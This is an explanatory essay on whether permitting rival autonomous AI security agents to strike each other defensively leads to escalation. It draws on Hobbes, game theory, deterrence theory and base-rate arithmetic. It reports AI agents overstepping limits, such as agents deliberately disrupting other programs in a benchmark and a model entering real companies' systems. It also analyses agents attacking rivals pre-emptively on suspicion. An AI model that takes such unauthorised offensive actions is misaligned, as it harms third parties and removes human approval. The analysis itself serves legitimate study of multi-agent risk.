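# Equal permission for autonomous agents to act defensively: does it escalate conflict or leave outcomes to relative power?

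## What does equal permission to act defensively mean?

A defensive permission is a rule that lets an agent use force, or disable another agent, to protect itself or what it guards. Equal permission gives every rival the same defensive permission, whatever its strength. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers, and later scholars of international relations, have argued about what happens when everyone holds such a permission and there is no higher authority above them. They mostly had people or states in mind, but the argument is now also relevant to AI agents, software systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools without a person approving each step.

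Two rival companies, Alder and Birch, each have an AI agent guarding their network. Each agent can break into the other company's systems and shut down the other agent. Birch's agent detects a burst of connections from Alder's servers, which could be the start of an attack or a badly configured backup job. Suppose both agents are permitted to attack whatever they judge to be a threat. Would this lead to more fights between the companies, or would the more capable agent win whatever the rules are?

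The example is invented, but most of its elements are real. By November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving AI-driven attack tools, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), and such an intrusion can go from first access to stolen data in minutes. In the same article, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. That delay is the practical argument for letting software decide. Agents have also strayed into other companies' systems. During a test in May 2026, an instance of Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies and then stopped on its own, according to IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI*, a German trade report on Google's security work.

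### Permission, capability and motive

Whether Birch's agent strikes depends on what the rules allow (permission), what it can do (capability) and what it stands to gain (motive). Arguments about self-defence often fail to distinguish these.

An agent's motive for attacking can be predatory or pre-emptive. The predatory motive is what the agent gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. For example, it might win Alder's customers while Alder's website is down. The pre-emptive motive is what the agent gains by attacking instead of waiting when the rival is going to attack. An agent with no interest in Alder's business can still have a strong pre-emptive motive, because it would rather not be the one knocked offline.

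In practice, what an agent can do already differs from what it is permitted to do. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that every offensive system it reviewed could execute at least some actions autonomously, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones, and that developers generally deliberately confine the defensive systems to lower-risk work such as sorting alerts. Knack and Burke, whose work appears in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), concluded that defence agents need explicit limits on their authority before they take irreversible actions. The same survey notes that few existing mechanisms prevent escalation between agents that keep adapting to each other, a gap that matters for Alder and Birch.

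*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly measures how much permission matters by itself. The researchers gave agents built on 17 models an ordinary task that needed something another program was already using, such as a network port or space on a graphics processor. The agents had the technical privileges to stop the other program, but nobody had told them whether they were authorised to. They deliberately interfered with it in 57.1% of runs. Adding a sentence that authorised the agent to stop local processes raised the rate by 7.7 percentage points. Adding a sentence that asked it to leave existing work alone instead cut the rate by 6.9 points, to about half. Both sentences changed what the agents did about the conflict, but had little effect on how often they noticed it.

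So permission changed behaviour, though capability and the drive to complete the task seem to explain most of it. The experiment differs considerably from Alder and Birch because the other program could not strike back. It isolates the effect of permission when agents have nothing to fear and so no motive to act pre-emptively.

### Three rules for the two agents

Under a rule that no one may use force, Birch's agent may block the suspicious connections, isolate its own machines and wake a human. It may not touch anything of Alder's, even during an attack.

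Under permission after attack, an agent may act defensively only once a rival has attacked. The burst of connections is not enough, but if Alder's agent starts encrypting Birch's files, Birch's agent may shut it down. The rule depends on whether the rival attacked, so an agent that acts on a mistaken belief that it did has broken the rule.

Permission on suspicion allows a strike on a reasonable belief that an attack is coming, even if the belief is false. Under this rule, Birch's agent may disable Alder's agent that same night if the burst of traffic looks enough like the start of an attack, even if the traffic later turns out to have come from a backup job. A strike made because the attacker expects to be attacked is called a pre-emptive strike.

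When both agents have permission on suspicion, a mistake can start a fight in which neither breaks the rules. Suppose Birch's agent wrongly suspects Alder's agent and strikes it. Alder's agent is now under real attack, so it may use force in return, and the two companies are in a fight that neither wanted. Whether both agents could also be morally justified is a separate, disputed question. Under permission after attack, Birch's agent would have broken the rules by striking first, which would at least give someone a reason to restrain or penalise it.

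### What "more conflict" can mean

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict very broadly, as any outcome between parties with partly overlapping and partly clashing interests that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Overfishing and lawsuits both count. The definition suits a survey of risks, but this question requires separating how often fights start, how far they go, and who wins them, because a rule can change one of these without changing the others.

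The escalation view is that equal permission leads to first strikes and retaliation. It mainly concerns how often fights start and how far they go. The relative-power view, which mainly concerns who wins, is that the permission changes little because the stronger agent prevails either way. Relative power here means one agent's capacity to win a fight compared with its rival's.

Both can be true. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in a thousand alarming nights the no-force rule leads to 10 fights and permission to act on suspicion leads to 100, and that Alder's agent wins 80% of fights under either rule. The relative-power view is right that Alder's share of victories stays the same, and the escalation view is right that there is more conflict, with ten times as many fights. Birch's network goes down 80 times instead of 8, and Alder's goes down 20 times instead of 2. Even Alder, the stronger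 side, therefore has reason to dislike the permission, although its odds in each fight haven't changed.

The two views conflict only when one of them makes a stronger claim. Some people who stress relative power would deny the jump from 10 to 100. They would say that a strong agent attacks whenever it benefits from attacking, and that a rule nobody enforces will not stop it. On this view, permission has no effect, and only capability and motive matter. The modest shifts that Xie and colleagues measured are some evidence against this for current AI agents, which do respond, if unreliably, to what they are told they may do. Someone who believes that permission escalates conflict can in turn dispute the constant 80%. If there is a large first-strike advantage, meaning that an agent does much better by attacking first than by attacking at the same time or second, then a permission that rewards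 speed may let a weaker but quicker agent win fights it would otherwise lose.

According to the third position, the deterrence view, equal permission leads to fewer fights than the no-force rule. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. On this view, Alder's agent will leave Birch's agent alone if it knows that Birch's agent may hit back, and vice versa. This contradicts the escalation view on the number of fights, but the two camps may have different rules in mind. A threat of retaliation needs only permission after attack, whereas the worry about escalation is strongest under permission on suspicion. Deterrence also depends on capability, because an agent disabled by a first strike cannot retaliate even if the rules allow it. And deterrence could make fights rarer but worse, if the few that break out continue through every round of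 retaliation that the rules permit.

### Hobbes's argument

The classic source for this is chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), where Thomas Hobbes asks how people would live with no common power over them. He begins from rough equality. People differ in strength, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because people's abilities are roughly equal, so are their hopes. When two people want something they cannot both have, each has some prospect of getting it by force, and they become enemies.

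Distrust follows, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". Anyone who has something worth taking can expect others to come for it. The most reasonable protection, he argues, is "anticipation": to master as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. Many people would happily live within modest bounds, but a few enjoy conquest for its own sake and keep expanding, and someone who only defended themselves would not last long against them. The modest therefore have to expand too. Hobbes concludes that there are three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. Gain corresponds to the predatory motive and safety to the pre-emptive one.

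In chapter 14, Hobbes adds a permission to this account of fear. Each person has the right to do anything that, in his own judgement, best preserves his life. Everyone has this right equally, and nobody else reviews the judgement. This is the widest form of equal permission on suspicion, since the suspicion need not even be reasonable. Alder's and Birch's agents would be in much the same position if the rules required a reasonable belief but nobody ever checked, before or after a strike, whether it was reasonable.

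Both the escalation view and the relative-power view have precedents in Hobbes. On the frequency and fear of violence, he holds that such a right leaves nobody secure, "how strong or wise soever he be", and that people then live in a state of war even on days without fighting, since war consists in the known readiness to fight. He also addresses who ends up with what, writing that without a common power there is no property, and a thing is "every man's that he can get" for as long as he can keep it.

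Hobbes proposes that people give up the wide right together, each keeping only as much liberty against others as he would grant them against himself. Someone who gave it up alone would leave himself open to attack. But nobody can be understood to have given up the right to resist an assault on his life. In terms of the three rules, Hobbes wants everyone to move together from permission on suspicion to something like permission after attack, with a common power to enforce the change.

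Hobbes's argument seems to fit software only in part. Rough equality is plausible in one respect, since a single unpatched flaw may let a weak agent disable a strong one. But Hobbes's people fear death, which is final, whereas AI systems are easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues point out, and a company whose agent goes down can often start another copy. That ought to weaken the motive to strike first, although a new copy does not bring back stolen data. Hobbes himself allowed that the argument loses some of its force when the parties change. He says that kings keep their weapons pointed at one another in a permanent posture of war, but because they protect their subjects' industry, this does not cause the misery that lawless individuals suffer.

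### Games, equilibria and the security dilemma

Later writers restated Hobbes's reasoning in terms of game theory. A game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes the possibility that no player intended the outcome. A game can be as simple as the one in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where AI models choose in each period between "attack" and "do nothing", and play ends as soon as anyone attacks.

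A single round between Alder's and Birch's agents might look like this. The numbers are again invented, higher is better, and each pair lists Birch's result first.

| | Alder's agent waits | Alder's agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch's agent waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Birch's agent attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual waiting is an equilibrium because each agent gets 3, and switching to attack would bring only 2. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, even though both agents prefer peace, because each gets 1 and an agent that switched to waiting would get 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same structure for two states deciding whether to race towards artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In a trust dilemma,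 neither side has a predatory motive, and they fight because each expects the other to attack. The payoffs determine how confident each must be in the other before waiting becomes the better choice.

If the payoff for attacking a peaceful rival were 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, so mutual attack would be the only equilibrium. Reassurance could not solve this problem, because an agent that did not fear attack would still gain by attacking.

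The table also shows what a permission does. Suppose someone enforces the no-force rule with a penalty of 2 points for any attack. Attacking a peaceful rival now brings 0 instead of 2, and attacking an attacker brings −1 instead of 1. Since waiting brings 0 against an attacker, mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium. Permission on suspicion lifts the penalty from an agent that reasonably expects an attack, so mutual attack returns as the second, worse equilibrium. If nobody was enforcing the penalty, the permission changes nothing in the table, which gives some support to the relative-power view.

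The political scientist John Herz named the wider pattern in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He wrote that where groups live side by side with no higher authority, each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, and acquires power to be safe. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Herz was thinking of the accumulation of power, but a broader permission can have the same effect even if no one acquires a new weapon. If only Birch lets its agent strike on suspicion, Alder is in more danger and has a reason to loosen its own agent's rules.

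Good intentions do not solve the problem, because states that are sure of each other's present goodwill still cannot rule out that the other will turn aggressive later, and cannot credibly guarantee their own future conduct, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* This uncertainty is probably greater for software, since an overnight update can replace a peaceful agent with a different one. However, Jervis also argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, and a company that can restore its systems within the hour has less to lose by waiting than a state facing invasion. Agents might also be able to inspect one another, or make commitments that a rival can verify, which governments find very hard to do. Hammond and colleagues consider this a promising way to build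 trust, though they add that many of the existing results are still theoretical.

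## When does fear of attack make both sides strike first?

Alder's and Birch's agents both prefer mutual waiting to mutual attack, but this doesn't guarantee that they will wait. That depends on how likely each thinks the other is to attack, and on whether that fear can grow enough to give them a reason to attack.

### The householder and the burglar

The standard illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Each man might then shoot in self-defence because he expects the other to do the same.

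Schelling wanted to know whether fear of attack could make two people who reasoned correctly both strike first. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he called the suspected process a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack would grow as each side added its fear of what the other feared.

To test the idea, he assigned each player a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being surprised and 0 for a simultaneous attack. Each player also has a fixed chance of attacking when they shouldn't, whether through irrationality, by mistake or because they secretly prefer to attack. Both players know both chances. If the chance is 20% on each side and the rival has decided to wait, a player can expect 0.64 from waiting and 0.4 from attacking, so both wait. If the chance is 80% on each side, the player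 can expect 0.04 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so both attack.

If both players' chances of attacking are below 50%, their fears about each other's fears add nothing, and the danger stays at its initial level of about 20%. If either player's chance is above 50%, war is certain, because the other player has to attack in self-defence and the first player knows this. Mutual fear therefore doesn't gradually multiply the danger. As Schelling puts it, if the householder and the burglar both know the odds, neither has anything to fear beyond those odds.

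He did find gradual spirals in other settings. If people shoot out of nervousness, each person's nervousness increases the other's. A committee can behave similarly even if its members are all rational, because some will vote to attack at a lower level of danger than others, so a rise in danger makes a majority for attack more likely. Imperfect warning systems, which can give false alarms, have the same effect.

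A player can also gain by giving up its own ability to surprise the other. Suppose the burglar's chance of attacking for no good reason is 60% and the householder's is 20%. The householder now does better by shooting, partly because he gains an advantage from surprising the burglar. If he visibly couldn't surprise him, he would prefer to wait, the burglar would know it, and both could hold their fire. Schelling compares them to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, Birch might benefit from helping Alder detect a Birch attack in advance.

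### When fear causes attack and when it prevents it

Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* uses a story from Rousseau in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers stag to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave is better off chasing a rabbit himself, because otherwise he may get nothing. Alder's and Birch's agents face the same problem, which is called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma. With the payoffs in their table, an agent does better to wait if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to attack, and to attack if it thinks the likelihood is higher.

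This reverses if attacking a peaceful rival brings 4 instead of 2 and mutual attack brings −1 instead of 1. An agent then does better to hold back if it expects to be attacked (0 rather than −1) and to attack if it expects its rival to wait (4 rather than 3). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. Fear of attack now makes an agent hold back, and the danger comes from an agent that is confident its rival will give way. Jervis notes that each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, whereas in a stag hunt it should try to convince the other that it is peaceful.

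The effect of equal permission depends on which game the two sides are in. If Birch announces that its agent may strike, Alder will fear an attack in either game. In chicken, that fear makes Alder more careful, but in a stag hunt it gives Alder a reason to strike first.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models two players who each hold part of a disputed territory and decide whether to claim more. If both do, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. The game resembles chicken when fighting causes very large losses, and a stag hunt when those losses are small and whoever moves first has a large advantage.

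The second result isn't obvious, because a bigger first-mover advantage has two effects. It makes waiting more dangerous if the rival attacks, but makes attacking more attractive if the rival waits. The first effect is larger only because Baliga and Sjöström assume that losing territory hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Most companies probably care more about losing their own data than about gaining the same amount of a competitor's. An AI agent might not, if its developers trained it to maximise a score in which equal losses and gains cancel out.

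On these results, Alder and Birch's situation is probably closer to a stag hunt than that of two nuclear powers, because a fight between their agents is expensive but survivable and surprise helps a great deal. Talking should therefore be useful. Baliga and Sjöström report from their earlier work that in games like the stag hunt, communication between the two sides can restore trust, but a hostile outsider can set off a spiral of fear by sending its own messages. This suggests that the agents would need to know who was talking to them.

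### Can defence work, and can a rival recognise it?

According to Jervis, two further conditions affect how dangerous fear is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This is partly a matter of money, since both sides can afford to be secure if a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack. But the decision to strike depends on whether a side with a given set of weapons does better by attacking or by absorbing the other's attack. The second is whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

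| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive moves look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Defensive moves are recognisable** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can matter more than the actual balance. Jervis writes that governments in 1914 hurried to attack because they thought whoever moved first could break up the enemy's mobilisation. Trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage. If governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Their navies, by contrast, prepared to defend themselves from the start, because everyone knew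 that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it impossible to force a fleet out of its harbour.

Accurate beliefs aren't always safer, however. The nuclear forces of the 1950s were vulnerable to a first strike, and Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. An AI agent that is better at strategic reasoning may therefore be quicker to notice that it should do so.

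Many defensive measures in computing are easy to recognise as defensive. Birch can patch its software, isolate its machines and keep backups without endangering Alder. But Birch could use a tool that disables Alder's agent either to answer an attack or to start one. The no-force rule allows only the harmless measures. Either kind of defensive permission gives Birch a reason to build the tool, and permission on suspicion also gives it a reason to keep the tool ready for immediate use, as it would if it were preparing a surprise attack.

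### How a few hostile agents can frighten the rest

In Schelling's test, each player knew exactly how likely the other was to attack without good reason, but real rivals often don't know what kind of opponent they have. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied this case in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), summarise the result as conflict by contagion, caused by uncertainty about the other side's type. A small chance that the rival is hostile makes the least trusting of the peaceful players attack, which frightens slightly more trusting players into attacking, and so on.

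An invented extension of the Alder and Birch table shows the steps. Suppose companies differ in how much they would enjoy knocking a competitor offline, and that this amount, g, is spread evenly between −0.9 and 1.1. Each agent knows only its own company's g, which is added to its payoff whenever it attacks. If the rival attacks with probability p, the expected payoff is 3(1 − p) from waiting and 2 − p + g from attacking, so the agent attacks when g is greater than 1 − 2p.

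An agent that is sure its rival is peaceful attacks only if its g is above 1, which is true of the 5% of agents that are hostile. The other 95% prefer peace, but they know that 5% of rivals will attack regardless. This lowers the cut-off to 0.9, and 10% of agents are above that. If 10% attack, the cut-off falls to 0.8 and 15% attack. Each round of reasoning adds another five percentage points to the share that attacks, until every agent does.

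Attacks can also stop spreading early. If g ranges from −2.9 to 1.1, companies differ more, and fewer of them are close to the cut-off at each step. Hostile companies make up 2.5%, and the fear they cause raises the share that attacks to 5%, where it stops. A few hostile agents can therefore make everyone attack or only double a small risk, depending on how many peaceful agents are already almost frightened enough to attack.

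This multiplies fear even when nobody is nervous or irrational. Schelling's two players did not differ in temperament. They had the same payoffs and knew each other's chances, so fear could not spread from one player to a slightly more fearful one.

The range may be narrower or wider for AI agents than for people. If most companies buy their agents from a few developers, the agents may respond to danger in similar ways, and in the example that similarity makes the contagion worse. But a company that knows which model its rival uses can test that model in advance, so it may be less uncertain about it, though it would still have to guess the rival's instructions.

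### When peace can hold

Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that peace can break down even if both sides are peaceful and nearly certain of each other's situation. In their model, two groups choose between peace and attack in every period. If both choose peace, each receives that period's benefits and they choose again. Once either attacks, each side receives a fixed payoff for the whole conflict: F for striking a peaceful rival first, W for striking at the same time, and S for being struck while peaceful. They assume that F > W > S, so there is always a first-strike advantage.

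V is the value of lasting peace. If peace brings 1 point per period, and each side values a point next period at 90% of a point now, then V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The predatory motive is F − V, and the pre-emptive motive is W − S.

Suppose first that all the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. Peace can then hold if V is at least F, as it is when V = 10 and F = 8. How bad it is to be surprised doesn't matter, because neither side expects a surprise while the peace lasts.

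Now suppose that the benefits of peace vary from period to period, and that each side estimates them with a small, separate error. Alder's agent might estimate the current benefits to be slightly higher than Birch's agent does. Because their estimates can differ, neither side can be sure what the other will do. This uncertainty is called strategic risk. In the most peaceful equilibrium, each side keeps the peace as long as its own estimate is above some cut-off.

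Consider an agent whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. Its rival's estimate is about as likely to be a little lower as a little higher, so for this agent an attack is roughly a coin toss. If it waits, it gets V or S with equal probability. If it attacks, it gets F or W. Waiting is better only if V + S is greater than F + W, which can be rearranged as:

**V > F + W − S**

More accurate information doesn't remove the problem. Smaller errors bring the two estimates closer together, but neither agent learns whose is lower, so an agent at the cut-off still considers its rival's estimate equally likely to be above or below its own. This is a simplified argument for equal rivals. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove a general version, which takes a different form when one side is stronger.

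With V = 10, F = 8, W = 4 and S = 1, the right-hand side of the second test is 8 + 4 − 1 = 11. Peace is worth only 10, so it fails this test although it passed the first. If the rival is equally likely to wait or attack, waiting brings an average of 5.5 and attacking brings 6. An agent would prefer to wait only if it were more than 60% sure that its rival was peaceful. Neither agent has a predatory motive, since attacking a peaceful rival yields 2 points less than leaving it alone. They fight because being surprised, which yields 1, is much worse than fighting on equal terms, which yields 4.

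The condition identifies when peace is possible, but meeting it doesn't guarantee peace. Mutual attack is always an equilibrium in this model, because neither side wants to be the only one waiting.

### What a permission changes

As in the earlier table, a 2-point penalty can represent a rule, but here it applies only to striking a rival that had not attacked. F falls from 8 to 6, and the right-hand side of the condition becomes 6 + 4 − 1 = 9. This is less than the 10 points from peace, so peace can now hold. Each agent needs to be only about 43% sure that the other is peaceful. The penalty illustrates how a permission rule could affect the payoffs and isn't part of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's paper.

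With these numbers, an unprovoked attacker has to lose more than 1 point on average to the penalty. If attackers lose the 2 points only half the time, because it is hard to prove who attacked or nobody investigates, the average penalty is 1 point, the right-hand side is 10 and the margin for peace is gone. Permitting strikes on suspicion can have the same effect. If half of all strikes on peaceful rivals rest on a reasonable suspicion and so go unpunished, the average penalty is again only 1 point. Peace may then no longer be possible, even though the agents' aims and abilities haven't changed.

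Permission after attack works differently, by letting the victim respond. Alder then gains less from a surprise attack, and Birch loses less. In this example, F falls by 1 and S rises by 1, and both changes make peace easier. The table combines these changes with the penalty and keeps V at 10.

| | F | W | S | F + W − S | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, victim does not hit back | 8 | 4 | 1 | 11 | No |
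| Penalty, victim does not hit back | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| No penalty, victim hits back | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Penalty, victim hits back | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | Yes, with the most room |

The last row shows permission after attack, and the row above it shows permission on suspicion so loose that every attacker can find an excuse. The deterrence view is right that letting victims hit back can prevent a war, in this example even if nobody punishes first strikes. The escalation view is also right that excusing first strikes makes peace more fragile, because the value of peace then has to exceed 9 instead of 7. Permission on suspicion mainly adds the freedom to strike earlier. It adds little to deterrence, since an agent could already retaliate after an attack.

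The example assumes the victim can still respond after the first strike. If Alder's first strike disables Birch's agent completely, the two lower rows become the same as the two upper ones, and a loose permission to strike on suspicion leads to the one case where peace cannot hold.

### Why stronger weapons can make peace harder

The usual case for deterrence is that more destructive weapons keep the peace by making war less attractive. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, this is always true under common knowledge. Arming both sides equally makes conflict worse for everyone and lowers F, the payoff from striking first, so peace is easier to sustain.

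Under strategic risk, the effect depends on who suffers most. Suppose that both sides start with light weapons and then move to heavier ones. The numbers are invented, and V is still 10.

| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | F + W − S | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Moderately destructive | 7.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 11 | No |
| Overwhelming | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |

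The move to moderately destructive weapons makes every kind of war worse, especially for the victim of a surprise attack. The pre-emptive motive grows from 1 to 3.5, which more than offsets the fall in F. With overwhelming weapons, everyone loses nearly everything no matter who strikes first, so neither motive for attacking remains.

In the paper's more detailed version, a first strike makes the attacker's weapons count for more and the victim's for less. If damage rises steeply once arms reach a certain level, as when a society armed with traditional weapons acquires machine guns, the victim of a surprise attack faces that rise at lower stocks than the attacker does. Chassang and Padró i Miquel get the opposite result for very large stocks by assuming that the difference between being surprised and fighting on equal terms is smallest there. They suggest that this helps explain why many people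 credit nuclear weapons with preventing direct war between the superpowers but blame semi-automatic weapons for fuelling civil wars in Africa. The peer-reviewed version, *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010), still reports that more weapons can make peace either easier or harder.

Baliga and Sjöström also find that moderately increasing the losses from conflict can be dangerous. If fighting would cause small losses and these rise somewhat, each side will concede more to avoid it, so making demands becomes more tempting. Further increases discourage challenges only when the losses are already very high. The danger comes from the hope that the rival will give in, whereas in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model it comes from the fear that the rival will strike.

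AI agents that can take a competitor offline for days, but can't destroy it, seem likely to fall in the middle range. That wouldn't mean they should become more destructive, because the model measures how easily peace can last, not how much harm follows when it fails. Making the victim of a surprise attack better off is a less dangerous way to meet the same condition. If Birch's backups raise S from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, the right-hand side falls from 11 to 9. But if the backups also raise W by 2, because they help just as much in a simultaneous fight, the right-hand side stays at 11. Backups therefore help if they specifically aid recovery from surprise, or if they make recovery so quick that Alder gains little from attacking.

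### Surviving the first strike

Two gunfighters who can each kill the other are not safe, because whoever shoots first survives. If both were certain to live long enough to shoot back accurately, Schelling argues, neither would gain much by drawing first or have much reason to fear that the other would. He applied this to nuclear weapons, where deterrence is stable only if each side can strike back after being hit, which is called a second-strike capability. This capability depends on what survives the first strike. By his reckoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive.

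Fewer weapons aren't always safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at its forces has an even chance of destroying one. If it starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A rival that secretly builds a few extra missiles can upset the balance when the numbers are small, but hardly affects it when they are large.

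Missile submarines were the clearest example of a force that could survive a first strike. Schelling thought the United States should want the Soviet Union to have them too, because a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to panic and strike first. Jervis added that these submarines threatened cities but were of little use for hunting other submarines, so each side could build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. This was not true of land-based missiles, which could destroy one another.

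The missile arithmetic applies to software only if the copies fail independently. Birch could run its agent in many places, but if every copy has the same flaw, Alder may be able to disable all of them with one attack. Separate systems, or a copy kept offline, would protect Birch better than many copies with the same flaw. It is also harder to show a rival how a software agent could retaliate. A government can announce that it has submarines without revealing where they are. But if Birch's planned response relies on a flaw in Alder's systems that Alder doesn't know about, demonstrating the response lets Alder fix the flaw, and keeping it secret doesn't deter Alder.

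Even if a state could still retaliate after an attack, its threat to do so deters only if it is believable. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that a state wouldn't deliberately launch a nuclear first strike against a rival with a credible second strike unless its own existence were threatened. States still fight over lesser stakes, and those fights can escalate by accident. In his model, a higher risk of accidental escalation makes conflict worse for both sides, which discourages the challenger but can also make the defender less willing to respond. Where deterrence depends on that willingness, the defender may need stronger conventional forces than it would without nuclear weapons.

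Birch has a similar problem if retaliating could bring down its own customers' systems as well as Alder's. Its agent may be permitted to retaliate, but Alder may reasonably doubt that Birch would let it. Birch could remove that doubt by making retaliation automatic, but then the agent would also retaliate if it mistook a backup job for an attack.

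## What changes when the permission covers mistaken threats?

The harm from permitting agents to act defensively on suspicion depends partly on how often they mistake harmless events for attacks and on what they do after a mistake.

### From a false alarm to a justified reply

Suppose Birch's agent mistakes Alder's backup job for an attack and knocks out the server that runs Alder's agent. A standby copy of Alder's agent starts up, correctly traces the strike to Birch and hits back, this time in response to a real attack.

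Birch's agent now faces a real attack from Alder. Its logs show strange traffic, then its own defensive strike, then an attack by the company it suspected. Unless someone looks into the backup job, the agent has more evidence that Alder is hostile than it had before its mistake, and it may strike again.

Only the first strike relies on permission to act on suspicion, because every later strike responds to a real attack. Deterrence does little to prevent that first strike. The threat of retaliation discourages an agent from starting a fight, but Birch's agent thinks Alder has already started one. Deterrence helps only indirectly, by giving an agent that could survive a first strike less reason to hurry.

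Permission to act on suspicion covers mistakes that international law normally does not excuse. Leys accepts that a state may act against an attack so imminent that it leaves no time to deliberate, but argues that a reasonable mistake is normally no defence (*Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, 2020). The International Court of Justice requires force in self-defence to be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and force can't meet that requirement if there was no attack. A state whose autonomous weapon fires by mistake should therefore expect others to hold it responsible.

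Leys also doubts that the victim would always have a legal right to strike back. The court has treated sending fighters into another country as an armed attack, but not supplying weapons to fighters there. If judges class autonomous weapons as weapons rather than fighters, a strike that no human ordered might not count as an armed attack. The fight would then legally have to end after the first strike, to the disadvantage of the side that did nothing wrong. Leys acknowledges that people may doubt this reading and that courts may not adopt it.

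A mistake can also give both sides a reason not to escalate. Leys suggests governments that want to avoid war may prefer to blame a strike on a technical fault. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" Iranian commander had done it by mistake. According to an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, Trump had ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyber-attacks instead. The drone had no crew, which probably made restraint easier. The essay also cites wargames by the researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

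This way out depends on the other side accepting the explanation. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's computerised defence system misidentified it as a fighter jet. Iranian leaders rejected the American explanation that it was an accident and called it deliberate. The Forge essay presents this as a case of escalation, but the evidence it gives is of lasting hostility rather than a counterstrike.

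### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the events Birch's agent examines is an attack. Its detector raises an alarm for 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, and the rules permit a strike after any alarm. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and 95 of these trigger alarms. The other 99,900 are harmless, and 999 of them also trigger alarms. Since 999 of the 1,094 alarms are false, about 91% of the strikes that the rules permit would hit a harmless party.

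The detector classifies 99% of events correctly, but harmless events are so common that its 1% misfire rate produces more false alarms than there are attacks. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Birch would have to cut the misfire rate to about 0.1% to make half of the alarms real.

A stricter rule could treat a 9% chance of attack as too low for a reasonable belief that one is coming. Much therefore depends on whether "reasonable" means that the detector went off or that an attack was actually likely. Someone could still defend striking at 9% if the stakes were high enough. But there would be more than ten mistaken strikes for every correct one, so to justify them, the average correct strike would have to prevent more than ten times the harm that the average mistaken one causes. Birch might disagree with everyone else about this if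 it ignored Alder's losses.

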